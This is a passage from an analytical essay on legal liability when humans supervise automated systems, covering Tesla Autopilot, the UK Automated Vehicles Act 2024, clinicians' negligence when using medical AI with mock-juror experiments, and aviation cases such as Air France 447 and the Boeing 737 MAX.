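Tesla and Uber each had a person watch a machine that rarely needed help, and each had data that could show whether the person was watching. Tesla recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts, and Uber had video of its operators. A developer can sometimes say that it reasonably expected people to pay attention, but this is much less convincing when its own records show that a particular person does not.

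Such records make the supervisor's next lapse easy to foresee, so it is less likely to count as a superseding cause. They can also increase the developer's share by proving that it knew about the risk. Records from a prescribing system showing that a pharmacist approved every order in three seconds would have the same effects if the developer or the hospital saw them and did nothing.

Tesla replies that any safety feature may make a few drivers reckless while protecting many others. If that is right, a court should hesitate to call automated steering itself a defect. But Tesla could have suspended the feature for anyone who kept ignoring its warnings while preserving the benefit for attentive drivers.

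A driver is still partly to blame when the product encouraged inattention. McGee's 67% share of the blame is easy to understand because he was speeding, knew he had to watch the road and had received many warnings. A driver who kept to the speed limit but lost concentration after an hour of uneventful automated driving would deserve a smaller share, since people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

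### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead removes the duty to supervise. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify, because it needed a driver to watch the road.

In an authorised car that may still need a human driver for part of a trip, the person in the driving seat is called the "user-in-charge". While the system drives, that person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car is driven, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance.

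The user's immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. The Act calls this request a transition demand. The user must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time and be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. A user who slept through the demand could be prosecuted like any other driver, but the company would also have to explain why the car did not come to a safe stop.

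The Act does not specify how many seconds are enough for a driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, an international standard for automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after a demand to take over before it begins an emergency stop. That may be enough time for a driver who is looking out of the window, but one absorbed in a film may need longer.

The immunity covers offences, not compensation. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the user or the developer was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer.

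The 2024 Act also creates offences for marketing that could confuse people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself. Prosecutors would not have to show that a particular driver had believed the advertisement, a point on which the evidence about McGee was weak.

In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The handover rules will be hardest to apply to a user who takes control in time but crashes a few seconds later. The car will no longer be driving itself, so a court may have to decide what a careful person who had just looked up could have done.

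## Medicine: what the law expects of a careful reviewer

McGee's carelessness was easy to identify, because every driver knows to look at the road. A radiologist's mistake is harder to judge, because a faint patch on a scan may be a small bleed or nothing at all, and two competent radiologists can disagree about it. If software has also analyzed the scan, a court has to decide how much weight a careful radiologist would have given the software's result.

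### The clinician's standard of care

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals in the same field would have supported the decision, even if others would have disagreed. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co expect this test to remain central when a clinician has used AI. A radiologist who overruled the software would therefore need expert testimony that responsible colleagues could have done the same, and the judge would have to find the experts' reasoning logical.

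The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not think AI lowers the professional standard. Mills & Reeve list several additional ways a clinician using AI can be careless, drawn from the Taskforce's statement, including failing to investigate or test a system, to understand its limits, and to supervise it properly. A doctor who uses a dosing tool to prescribe for a child, without knowing that nobody had tested it on children, may be negligent even if the dose looked plausible. But a hospital radiologist does not usually choose or test the software, so much of that list is the hospital's job. The radiologist's part is mainly to learn what the hospital teaches about the tool and to notice when it is going wrong.

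American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their specialty. The American Law Institute's new Restatement on medical malpractice (2024) instead uses the care that similar providers regard as competent. Michelle Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, quotes its comment that it should be no defence that many others provide "similarly deficient care". If most hospitals let radiologists approve AI output at a glance, a radiologist who did so would have a good defence under the older standard, but under the newer one the patient could win by showing that radiologists do not regard a glance as competent care.

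A patient who sues an American doctor must prove that the doctor's decision to follow or reject the software was unreasonable. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, explain that this is difficult because the doctor usually cannot see why a model produced its output. The model may also work well for most patients and badly for a few, and the patient must then show that the doctor should have known which group that patient was in.

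Mello illustrates the problem with a fictional patient, Mr Park, who is recovering from surgery. The hospital's AI checks 60 factors in his records every 15 minutes and alerts his nurse if his risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. Before the hospital bought the AI, nurses examined every patient at the start of a shift and used a simpler, less accurate calculator. His other illnesses and the operation have made his baseline readings unusual, so the AI misses his sepsis and he dies.

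The nurse can argue that the AI was better than the method it replaced. That is a good defence of using the AI, but a weaker defence of relying on the lack of an alert in Mr Park's case. A careful nurse who knew that unusual readings could cause the AI to make mistakes would have watched him more closely. If the hospital never told the nurses about that weakness, the stronger claim is against the hospital.

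### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A clinician may face a claim for following wrong advice without checking it, or for rejecting correct advice and so ignoring a warning. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* describes this dilemma for British clinicians. Either mistake can be negligent, but harm to the patient is not enough to make it so, because a court judges the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time.

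Suppose the AI marks a possible brain bleed and the radiologist sees none. If a responsible body of radiologists would also have seen none, the radiologist has a defence even if the AI was right. However, expert witnesses should consider what a careful radiologist would have done after the alarm. Knowing where to look, a careful radiologist might enlarge the image or ask a colleague. The radiologist does not have to agree with the alarm, but it can make a quick look inadequate when it would otherwise have been enough.

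A radiologist who wrongly agrees with the AI is in a similar position. Because the radiologist can read the scan independently, relying on the software is a poor excuse for misreading it. A nurse has a better reason to rely on a risk score built from 60 factors, since the nurse cannot easily recalculate it.

An AI may recommend an unusual treatment because it suits a particular patient, but a doctor who departs from standard care has traditionally taken a legal risk. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen warned in 2019 that malpractice law could therefore discourage doctors from following good but unorthodox advice. Researchers have since tested whether potential jurors judge doctors more harshly for departing from standard care.

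### Liability for not using AI

Clinicians cannot safely avoid the dilemma by refusing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the Taskforce's conclusion that failing to use AI may itself be negligent. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at identifying cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost, along with similar examples for auditors looking for fraud and solicitors reviewing large numbers of documents.

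*Bolam* should protect a radiologist who works without such a system as long as many responsible radiologists do the same. Under *Bolitho*, that protection depends on there being a logical reason not to use the system. Poor results on the hospital's own patients, a high price or too many false alarms would each be a logical reason, but a general dislike of computers probably would not. A court could therefore find negligence before every hospital has adopted the technology, though judges seldom reject a body of professional opinion as illogical.

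The target of the claim depends on who decided not to use the system. The patient can blame the radiologist for switching off software the hospital had bought, but if the hospital never bought it, the patient would have to criticise the hospital's decision instead.

The patient must also prove that the AI would have made a difference. Suppose the software detects 90% of tumours of this kind, and careful radiologists who have missed a tumour accept 55% of its correct alarms. Using the software would then have caught the tumour in just under half of such cases (0.90 × 0.55 = 49.5%), so the claim would fail. An expert may be able to refine this estimate by running the stored scan through the version of the software on sale at the time. If the software marks the tumour, the probability that using it would have made a difference rises to 55%, and the patient narrowly wins. Clyde & Co warn that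 it may be hard to reproduce what an AI would have shown, but this should be less of a problem for scans than for a chatbot whose answers depend on what the doctor typed.

### The chemotherapy experiments

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had consulted an AI. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Each participant read one of four versions of a short scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version.

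Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant a lower risk of liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts usually appoint their own medical experts, whose opinions often determine whether a doctor was negligent.

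| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, and this version unsurprisingly scored lowest in every group. Comparing scores for the same dose shows the AI's effect more clearly. In 2020, the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. The AI's support also raised the nonstandard dose's score by 1.22 points. Choosing the standard dose over the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points,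 so American participants gave more weight to the AI than to normal practice.

By 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings by 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Growing familiarity with AI might explain the fall. But attitudes may have changed less than these figures suggest, because in the second experiment the researchers recruited people through a different company, worded the question slightly differently, and excluded nearly half of the Americans who took part.

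These ratings give doctors a strong incentive to accept advice that matches standard care. Doctors have more freedom to use their own judgement when the AI recommends something unusual. In 2020, Americans rated accepting the nonstandard dose slightly higher than rejecting it, and in the later experiment no group showed a statistically significant difference between the two. This is evidence against the fear that jurors will punish doctors for following unorthodox advice. It also means that doctors gain no clear protection by rejecting the unusual dose and giving the standard one.

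The German physicians were generally more lenient than the American public, and they rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. They may have sympathised with a fellow doctor. They also came from four academic hospitals, where staff may be more comfortable with new technology than the average court expert.

The fivefold dose weakens all these results, because at a real trial an oncologist would explain what 4,500 mg does to a patient, and that evidence could easily outweigh the AI's recommendation. Participants were also told that the AI was an approved tool in routine use at the hospital, so a doctor who took dosing advice from a general chatbot would probably not get the same sympathy.

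### The missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 to judge one who had missed lung cancer. Versions of each case differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, what it had found. Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that participants answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

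With no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient in the bleed case. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, 72.9% did. When both had missed it, 50.0% did, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI. In the cancer case, about 79% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer, compared with about 64% or 65% in the other two versions.

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed, even though the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls this an "AI penalty". Part of this penalty may be justified, because a careful radiologist looks again after an alarm. Bernstein suspects that people also think of AI as almost infallible.

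Participants who learned how often the AI was wrong were more favourable to the radiologist. In one version, the AI had missed the bleed, and the share siding with the patient fell from 50.0% to 34.0% when participants read that only 1% of the scans it cleared contained one. In another, the AI had found the bleed, and participants were more forgiving of the radiologist who had overruled it when they read that half of its alarms were false.

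The second reaction is questionable. If half of the alarms are false, an alarm still means a roughly even chance of a dangerous bleed. That is a strong reason to examine the scan closely, even if the error rate also explains why radiologists tire of alarms. Lawyers should also check where an error rate comes from. The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how common bleeds are among the patients tested, so a figure from one hospital may be misleading in another.

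The results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI when it flags a scan, and a less obvious reason to rely on it when it doesn't. When the radiologist and a tool known to be accurate both missed the bleed, 34.0% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. A hospital that can prove its tool rarely misses anything might therefore make its radiologists feel safer about taking only a quick look at scans the tool has cleared.

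### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Members of the same group then tested whether the order in which the radiologist read the scan and saw the AI's result affected blame. *Nature Health* published the results in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and missed the bleed both times.

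According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 people (74.7%) who read about a single reading sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two readings. The latter figure is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, so the first reading may remove most of the extra blame associated with AI.

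The experiment could not separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of reading it before seeing the AI's answer. Participants may have rewarded effort, or they may have thought that a radiologist who reached an independent opinion was entitled to keep it. Hospitals would benefit from knowing which explanation is right, because two readings take more time. Bernstein acknowledges the extra time in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) and leaves each practice to weigh it against the legal benefit.

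A radiologist now has a reason to record an opinion before opening the AI's result. The record could help an honest radiologist prove they examined the scan. It might also improve care, because a first opinion is less likely to be influenced by an AI error. But the patient in the vignette suffered the same injury either way, and a court should still ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed on the second look, with the alarm on the screen.

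Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with the answer. Mello also recommends recording the reasons for accepting or rejecting the software's advice. An expert can check a specific note, such as "bright area is an old calcification, unchanged since 2023", but a standard sentence pasted into every report gives the clinician little protection.

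### The incentive to order more tests

Radiologists who disagree with an alarm can often protect themselves by ordering another test. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

Suppose a radiologist examines a flagged scan carefully and puts the chance of a bleed at 1 in 10,000. A missed bleed would cause a loss of $1,000,000. A second scan would cost $500 and prevent $100 of loss on average, so it would not be worth its price. But the radiologist does not pay the $500. If every missed bleed led to a claim, and the chance of losing matched the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, skipping the second scan would create an expected liability of about $73 if AI had flagged the original scan and $56 if no AI had been used.

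The radiologist therefore had a reason to order the unnecessary scan even before the hospital bought the AI, and the alarm makes that reason about 30% stronger. The real sums would be smaller because, as Mello points out, few negligent injuries lead to claims. Extra scans can also be medically justified. With these figures, a second scan is worth its cost whenever the chance of a bleed is greater than 1 in 2,000, and when half of the alarms are real, a radiologist should seldom put the chance lower than that.

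Agreeing with the alarm can be worse than ordering a test. The patient in the vignette had stroke symptoms and received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed far worse. If the radiologist had accepted a false alarm, doctors might have withheld the drug from someone who needed it. Neither radiology experiment included a patient harmed by a false alarm, so the results may make agreeing with the AI look legally safer than it is.

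In one survey, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review. The review also notes that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can later find any alarm the radiologist overruled.

### What the vignettes leave out

Participants in these four experiments read a few paragraphs and gave an opinion online. Real jurors hear witnesses for days, then argue with one another until enough of them agree. Deliberation might correct a naive faith in AI, or a confident juror might spread it. Each side would also call medical experts, who might influence jurors more than the software does.

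The participants considered only whether the clinician had behaved reasonably, so their answers do not show how they would have divided a loss among the clinician, the hospital and the developer. A juror who blames the radiologist for ignoring an alarm might still assign a large share of the loss to a hospital that allowed thirty seconds for each scan. The participants also awarded no money and faced no real doctor or patient.

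For these reasons, the differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages. A correct alarm probably makes the case harder to defend for a radiologist who overrules it, but the 72.9% figure does not mean that such a radiologist will lose 72.9% of trials. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and lawyers' guesses about juries affect the size of the settlement. In England a judge would decide the claim without a jury, so the results are less directly relevant there.

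### Court rulings on clinical software

Mello and Guha describe the case law on AI as sparse. They reviewed 803 American court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* that courts are only beginning to deal with these questions and have so far relied on traditional rules. Older software cases are therefore useful, especially since Mello and Guha found that judges do not seem to distinguish AI from other software.

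Some of these cases are about software that confused its users. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a badly designed screen had misled doctors about what they had ordered. Such a case helps a reviewer because the blame falls on the information the reviewer received. Other patients have sued because a doctor trusted a wrong result.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, concerns one such patient. Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic sent his test results to HeartWise, whose software sorted them into normal and abnormal. The report described his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

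His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial judge ruled against her on every claim. The Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment, which let her pursue the negligence claim against the doctors. According to Mello and Guha, she alleged that the doctors should have examined the software's result critically or reached the right answer on their own. But the doctors conceded that they had never asked the judge to dismiss that claim, so the ruling does not settle whether trusting the report was careless.

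The negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because its licence gave the doctors final responsibility for decisions. This result protects a developer more than the doctrine of superseding cause usually would. HeartWise did not need to show that the doctors' mistake was extraordinary, because the court found that it owed the patient no relevant duty. The reasoning resembles the learned intermediary rule for drug warnings and is open to the same objection when the software itself produces the error. Sampson had not signed the licence, and nothing suggests that he knew what it said.

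*Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, concerned a doctor who had followed a program's drug advice. Michelle Skounakis was already taking one weight-loss drug when her doctor, following the program, added Cytomel, a thyroid drug. She died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days. A cardiologist testifying for her husband said the doctor had failed to take a full medical history, prescribed the drugs to someone who did not meet the program's own weight criterion, and overlooked an official warning against using Cytomel for weight loss.

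One trial judge excluded the cardiologist's opinion, partly because he was not a software expert, and another then dismissed the case for lack of expert evidence. The appeals court reversed both decisions. The cardiologist did not need to understand the program's code to explain why its drug combination was dangerous, either for the claim against the doctor or for the claim against the company behind the program.

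That approach helps patients, who often cannot discover why a program made a mistake. It works best when any competent doctor would see that the recommendation is dangerous, and less well when the AI reads a scan slightly wrong. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and the court sent the case back for trial without finding anybody negligent.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that British clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for defective AI. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports that the Society thinks this could happen because the law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. The Society has an interest in moving liability to developers, but *Sampson* supports its concern. In that case, HeartWise escaped the negligence claim through its licence,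 while the doctors still faced a trial over a report its software produced.

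## Aviation: blame for pilots with limited control

Airlines used autopilots long before hospitals used AI, so aviation has decades of disputes about people who supervise machines. The pilot is the reviewer, the manufacturer is the developer and the airline is the deployer. Those disputes are a good test of the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

### The moral crumple zone

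Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. No gauge in the control room directly showed the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor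 "except for human failures".

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who complained of pain. The press learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. On her account, a pharmacist is more likely to be blamed if the wrong dose was visible on the screen.

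### Lawsuits over autopilots

The idea grew out of an earlier history of autopilots, Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015). They found that newspapers were calling automatic controls "foolproof" as early as 1916, but that responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots as machines took over more of the flying. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation, and according to Elish and Hwang, courts have consistently upheld it.

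The lawsuits the paper describes are more mixed than its title suggests. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the wake of a large jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, a court faulted a pilot for flying into clouds with his autopilot off. Both pilots were flying by hand, so in neither case did the court blame a human for what a machine did. The cases are closer to a claim against a radiologist for refusing to use a good AI tool.

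The autopilot did malfunction in *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), where a violent manoeuvre injured a passenger the day after the airline replaced part of the system. An appeals court held that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer. The airline and the manufacturer, not the pilots, had to answer for these failures.

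The narrower claim that autopilot makers rarely lose lawsuits has better support. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1962), a passenger plane had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The claim against the autopilot's maker, Bendix, failed because the equipment manual warned that this could happen. A guard would have protected passengers better than a warning in a manual. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that victims very seldom win such cases. One reason is that crashes tend to destroy the evidence of a malfunction, which would make it hard to prove even if nobody were inclined to blame pilots.

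Elish has varied in how much she claims about the law. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a 2016 summary of her work from the University of Miami School of Law, describes autopilots as "remarkably unaccountable" in both legal liability and public perception. The 2019 article is about cultural perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside, though she thinks perceptions can influence courts.

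### Whether the blame is misplaced

Elish does not set out a formal argument, but her reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. People deserve blame for an accident only to the extent that they could control what happened and knew, or should have known, what was going on.
2. Automation reduces both the operator's control and the operator's knowledge.
3. The press and the law go on blaming the operator as before.
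4. Operators therefore get more blame than they deserve.

The idea that blame requires control and knowledge goes back to Aristotle, and few philosophers reject it outright. But people can be responsible for their lack of control or knowledge. A drunk driver may have little control of the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for getting drunk. A pilot's confusion is therefore a good excuse if the airline never taught the right response, but a poor one if the pilot ignored the training.

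Automation reduces a pilot's control during routine flight. In an emergency it may increase that control, because an autopilot disconnects when it can't handle the situation. The pilot then has full control but little idea of what is happening, so lack of knowledge is often a better excuse than lack of control.

A defender of the traditional rule could reply that pilots accept final authority when they take the job, that airlines train them to handle failures, and that they can refuse to rely on the machine. Federal rules require that a pilot be able to disengage an autopilot quickly or overpower it. This reply is stronger for an airline captain than for the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe.

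Whether blame is justified still depends on what the pilot received in return for accepting that authority. Training justifies blame only if it covered the failure that occurred. The right to refuse is also limited, because the court in *Klein* blamed a pilot for not using the autopilot, and pilots cannot refuse to rely on software nobody has told them about.

A right to take over is also of little use without enough time to act. Elish and Hwang cite federal guidance for small aircraft that required designers to allow for a three-second delay after the pilot recognises a malfunction in cruising flight, and a one-second delay during an approach to land. They knew of no studies supporting either figure.

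### Why people are bad at taking over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a person who is rarely needed performs badly when the need arises. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest.

An operator who takes over in an emergency has less skill than before, because skills fade without practice. After only watching the process, the operator also has to work out what state it is in and what it is likely to do next, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. The operator cannot solve this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

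These problems get worse as the machine improves. A pharmacist who checks 200 orders a day will see four errors a day if the prescribing AI is wrong once in 50 orders, but only one every 50 working days if it is wrong once in 10,000. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

This is a reason not to treat a pilot's slow or clumsy takeover from automation as a purely personal failing. It also makes such a takeover foreseeable, so a manufacturer will have difficulty arguing that a confused pilot was a superseding cause. It is not a case against automation, which Elish agrees has made air travel much safer.

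### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. About four hours into the flight, ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

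A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The remedy was to push the nose down, as any trained pilot should know. The crew had about four minutes and twenty seconds between the icing and the impact, much more time than a pharmacist has with a twenty-second limit.

But the aircraft gave them confusing feedback. Elish explains that the stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The two pilots' control sticks were also not linked, so neither could feel that the other was doing the opposite.

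French investigators concluded in 2012 that the blocked sensors had set off the events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also cited poor feedback from the aircraft and insufficient training. Elish found that American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN, for example, didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

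The French courts spent much longer on the two companies, Airbus and Air France. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both of involuntary manslaughter. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the judge found four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. For instance, the cockpit display gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft was automatically sending to engineers on the ground. But she held that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal conviction. Both companies remained liable for compensation under civil law, where a probable link is normally enough.

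On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal reversed the acquittal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It found that Airbus should have programmed the display to explain the cause of the failure within seconds, introduced a proper stall recovery procedure, and warned airlines sooner. Airbus had also classed the sensor failure as "major", when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft. Air France had failed to train its crews for this situation and had learned too little from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each of these faults indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths.

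The court rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. It relied on expert evidence that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and concluded that a crew with the right procedure could have saved it. Airbus could have cited the same evidence to show that the pilots had time to act. Under the court's reasoning, the pilots lacked knowledge that the companies should have given them.

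Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than Elish, who accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. The ruling does not establish that the pilots' share of a civil claim would be zero, because a criminal court does not have to divide a loss. The Cour d'appel de Paris fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died.

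Air France and Airbus both announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, which reviews questions of law, so the case may not be over. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the conviction contradicts both the 2023 acquittal and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to drop the charges. French judges disagreed sharply about the same crash, which suggests that the causal question was close. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling, having joined the case to oppose putting sole responsibility on the crew.

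### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. On two flights, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A Lion Air jet crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

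Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise a known type of emergency and correct it within a few seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore relied on pilots as reviewers of its software despite evidence that even a skilled pilot could be too slow to correct its errors. A hospital would make the same mistake if it assumed that its pharmacists catch every wrong dose.

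The Lion Air crew had about twelve minutes to regain control, but Boeing had left the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The captain countered it more than twenty times without knowing what it was. Of the crews in the Air France and 737 MAX crashes, this one fits Elish's argument best, because it lacked both reliable control and the knowledge needed to regain it. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its reliance on a single sensor, poor maintenance, and mistakes by the crew.

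The Ethiopian crew knew more, since Boeing had sent airlines instructions after the first crash, but they had only six minutes. As instructed, they cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to undo the motor's effects by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the software. The American NTSB agreed that the software was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by properly following existing procedures.

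Boeing's chief executive made a similar point in April 2019, when he said pilots had not always completely followed the procedures. But in court, FlightGlobal reports, Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in November 2021 and agreed not to blame anyone else. AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes* adds that Boeing explicitly cleared the pilots, as well as the suppliers that had made the sensor and written the software to Boeing's specifications.

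Boeing's decision to clear the pilots is strong evidence against the idea that legal responsibility always ends up with the operator. But it was part of a deal in which the families gave up punitive damages, so no judge or jury decided how much the pilots had contributed. Boeing may have cleared them because a trial about fault would have cost it more.

The trials that followed decided only the amount of compensation. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) lists jury awards of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026, each to the family of one victim. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) describes how the widow of the Irish aid worker Mick Ryan reacted at the August trial when she heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility in open court for the first time. Boeing had settled nearly all the other claims confidentially,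 and only two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash remained. The criminal case against the company ended without a trial in November 2025.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a warning system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when their planes are on course to collide. *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) gives the timeline that the Spanish courts accepted. Thirty-six seconds before the impact, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. At almost the same moment, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend.

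The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb faster. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

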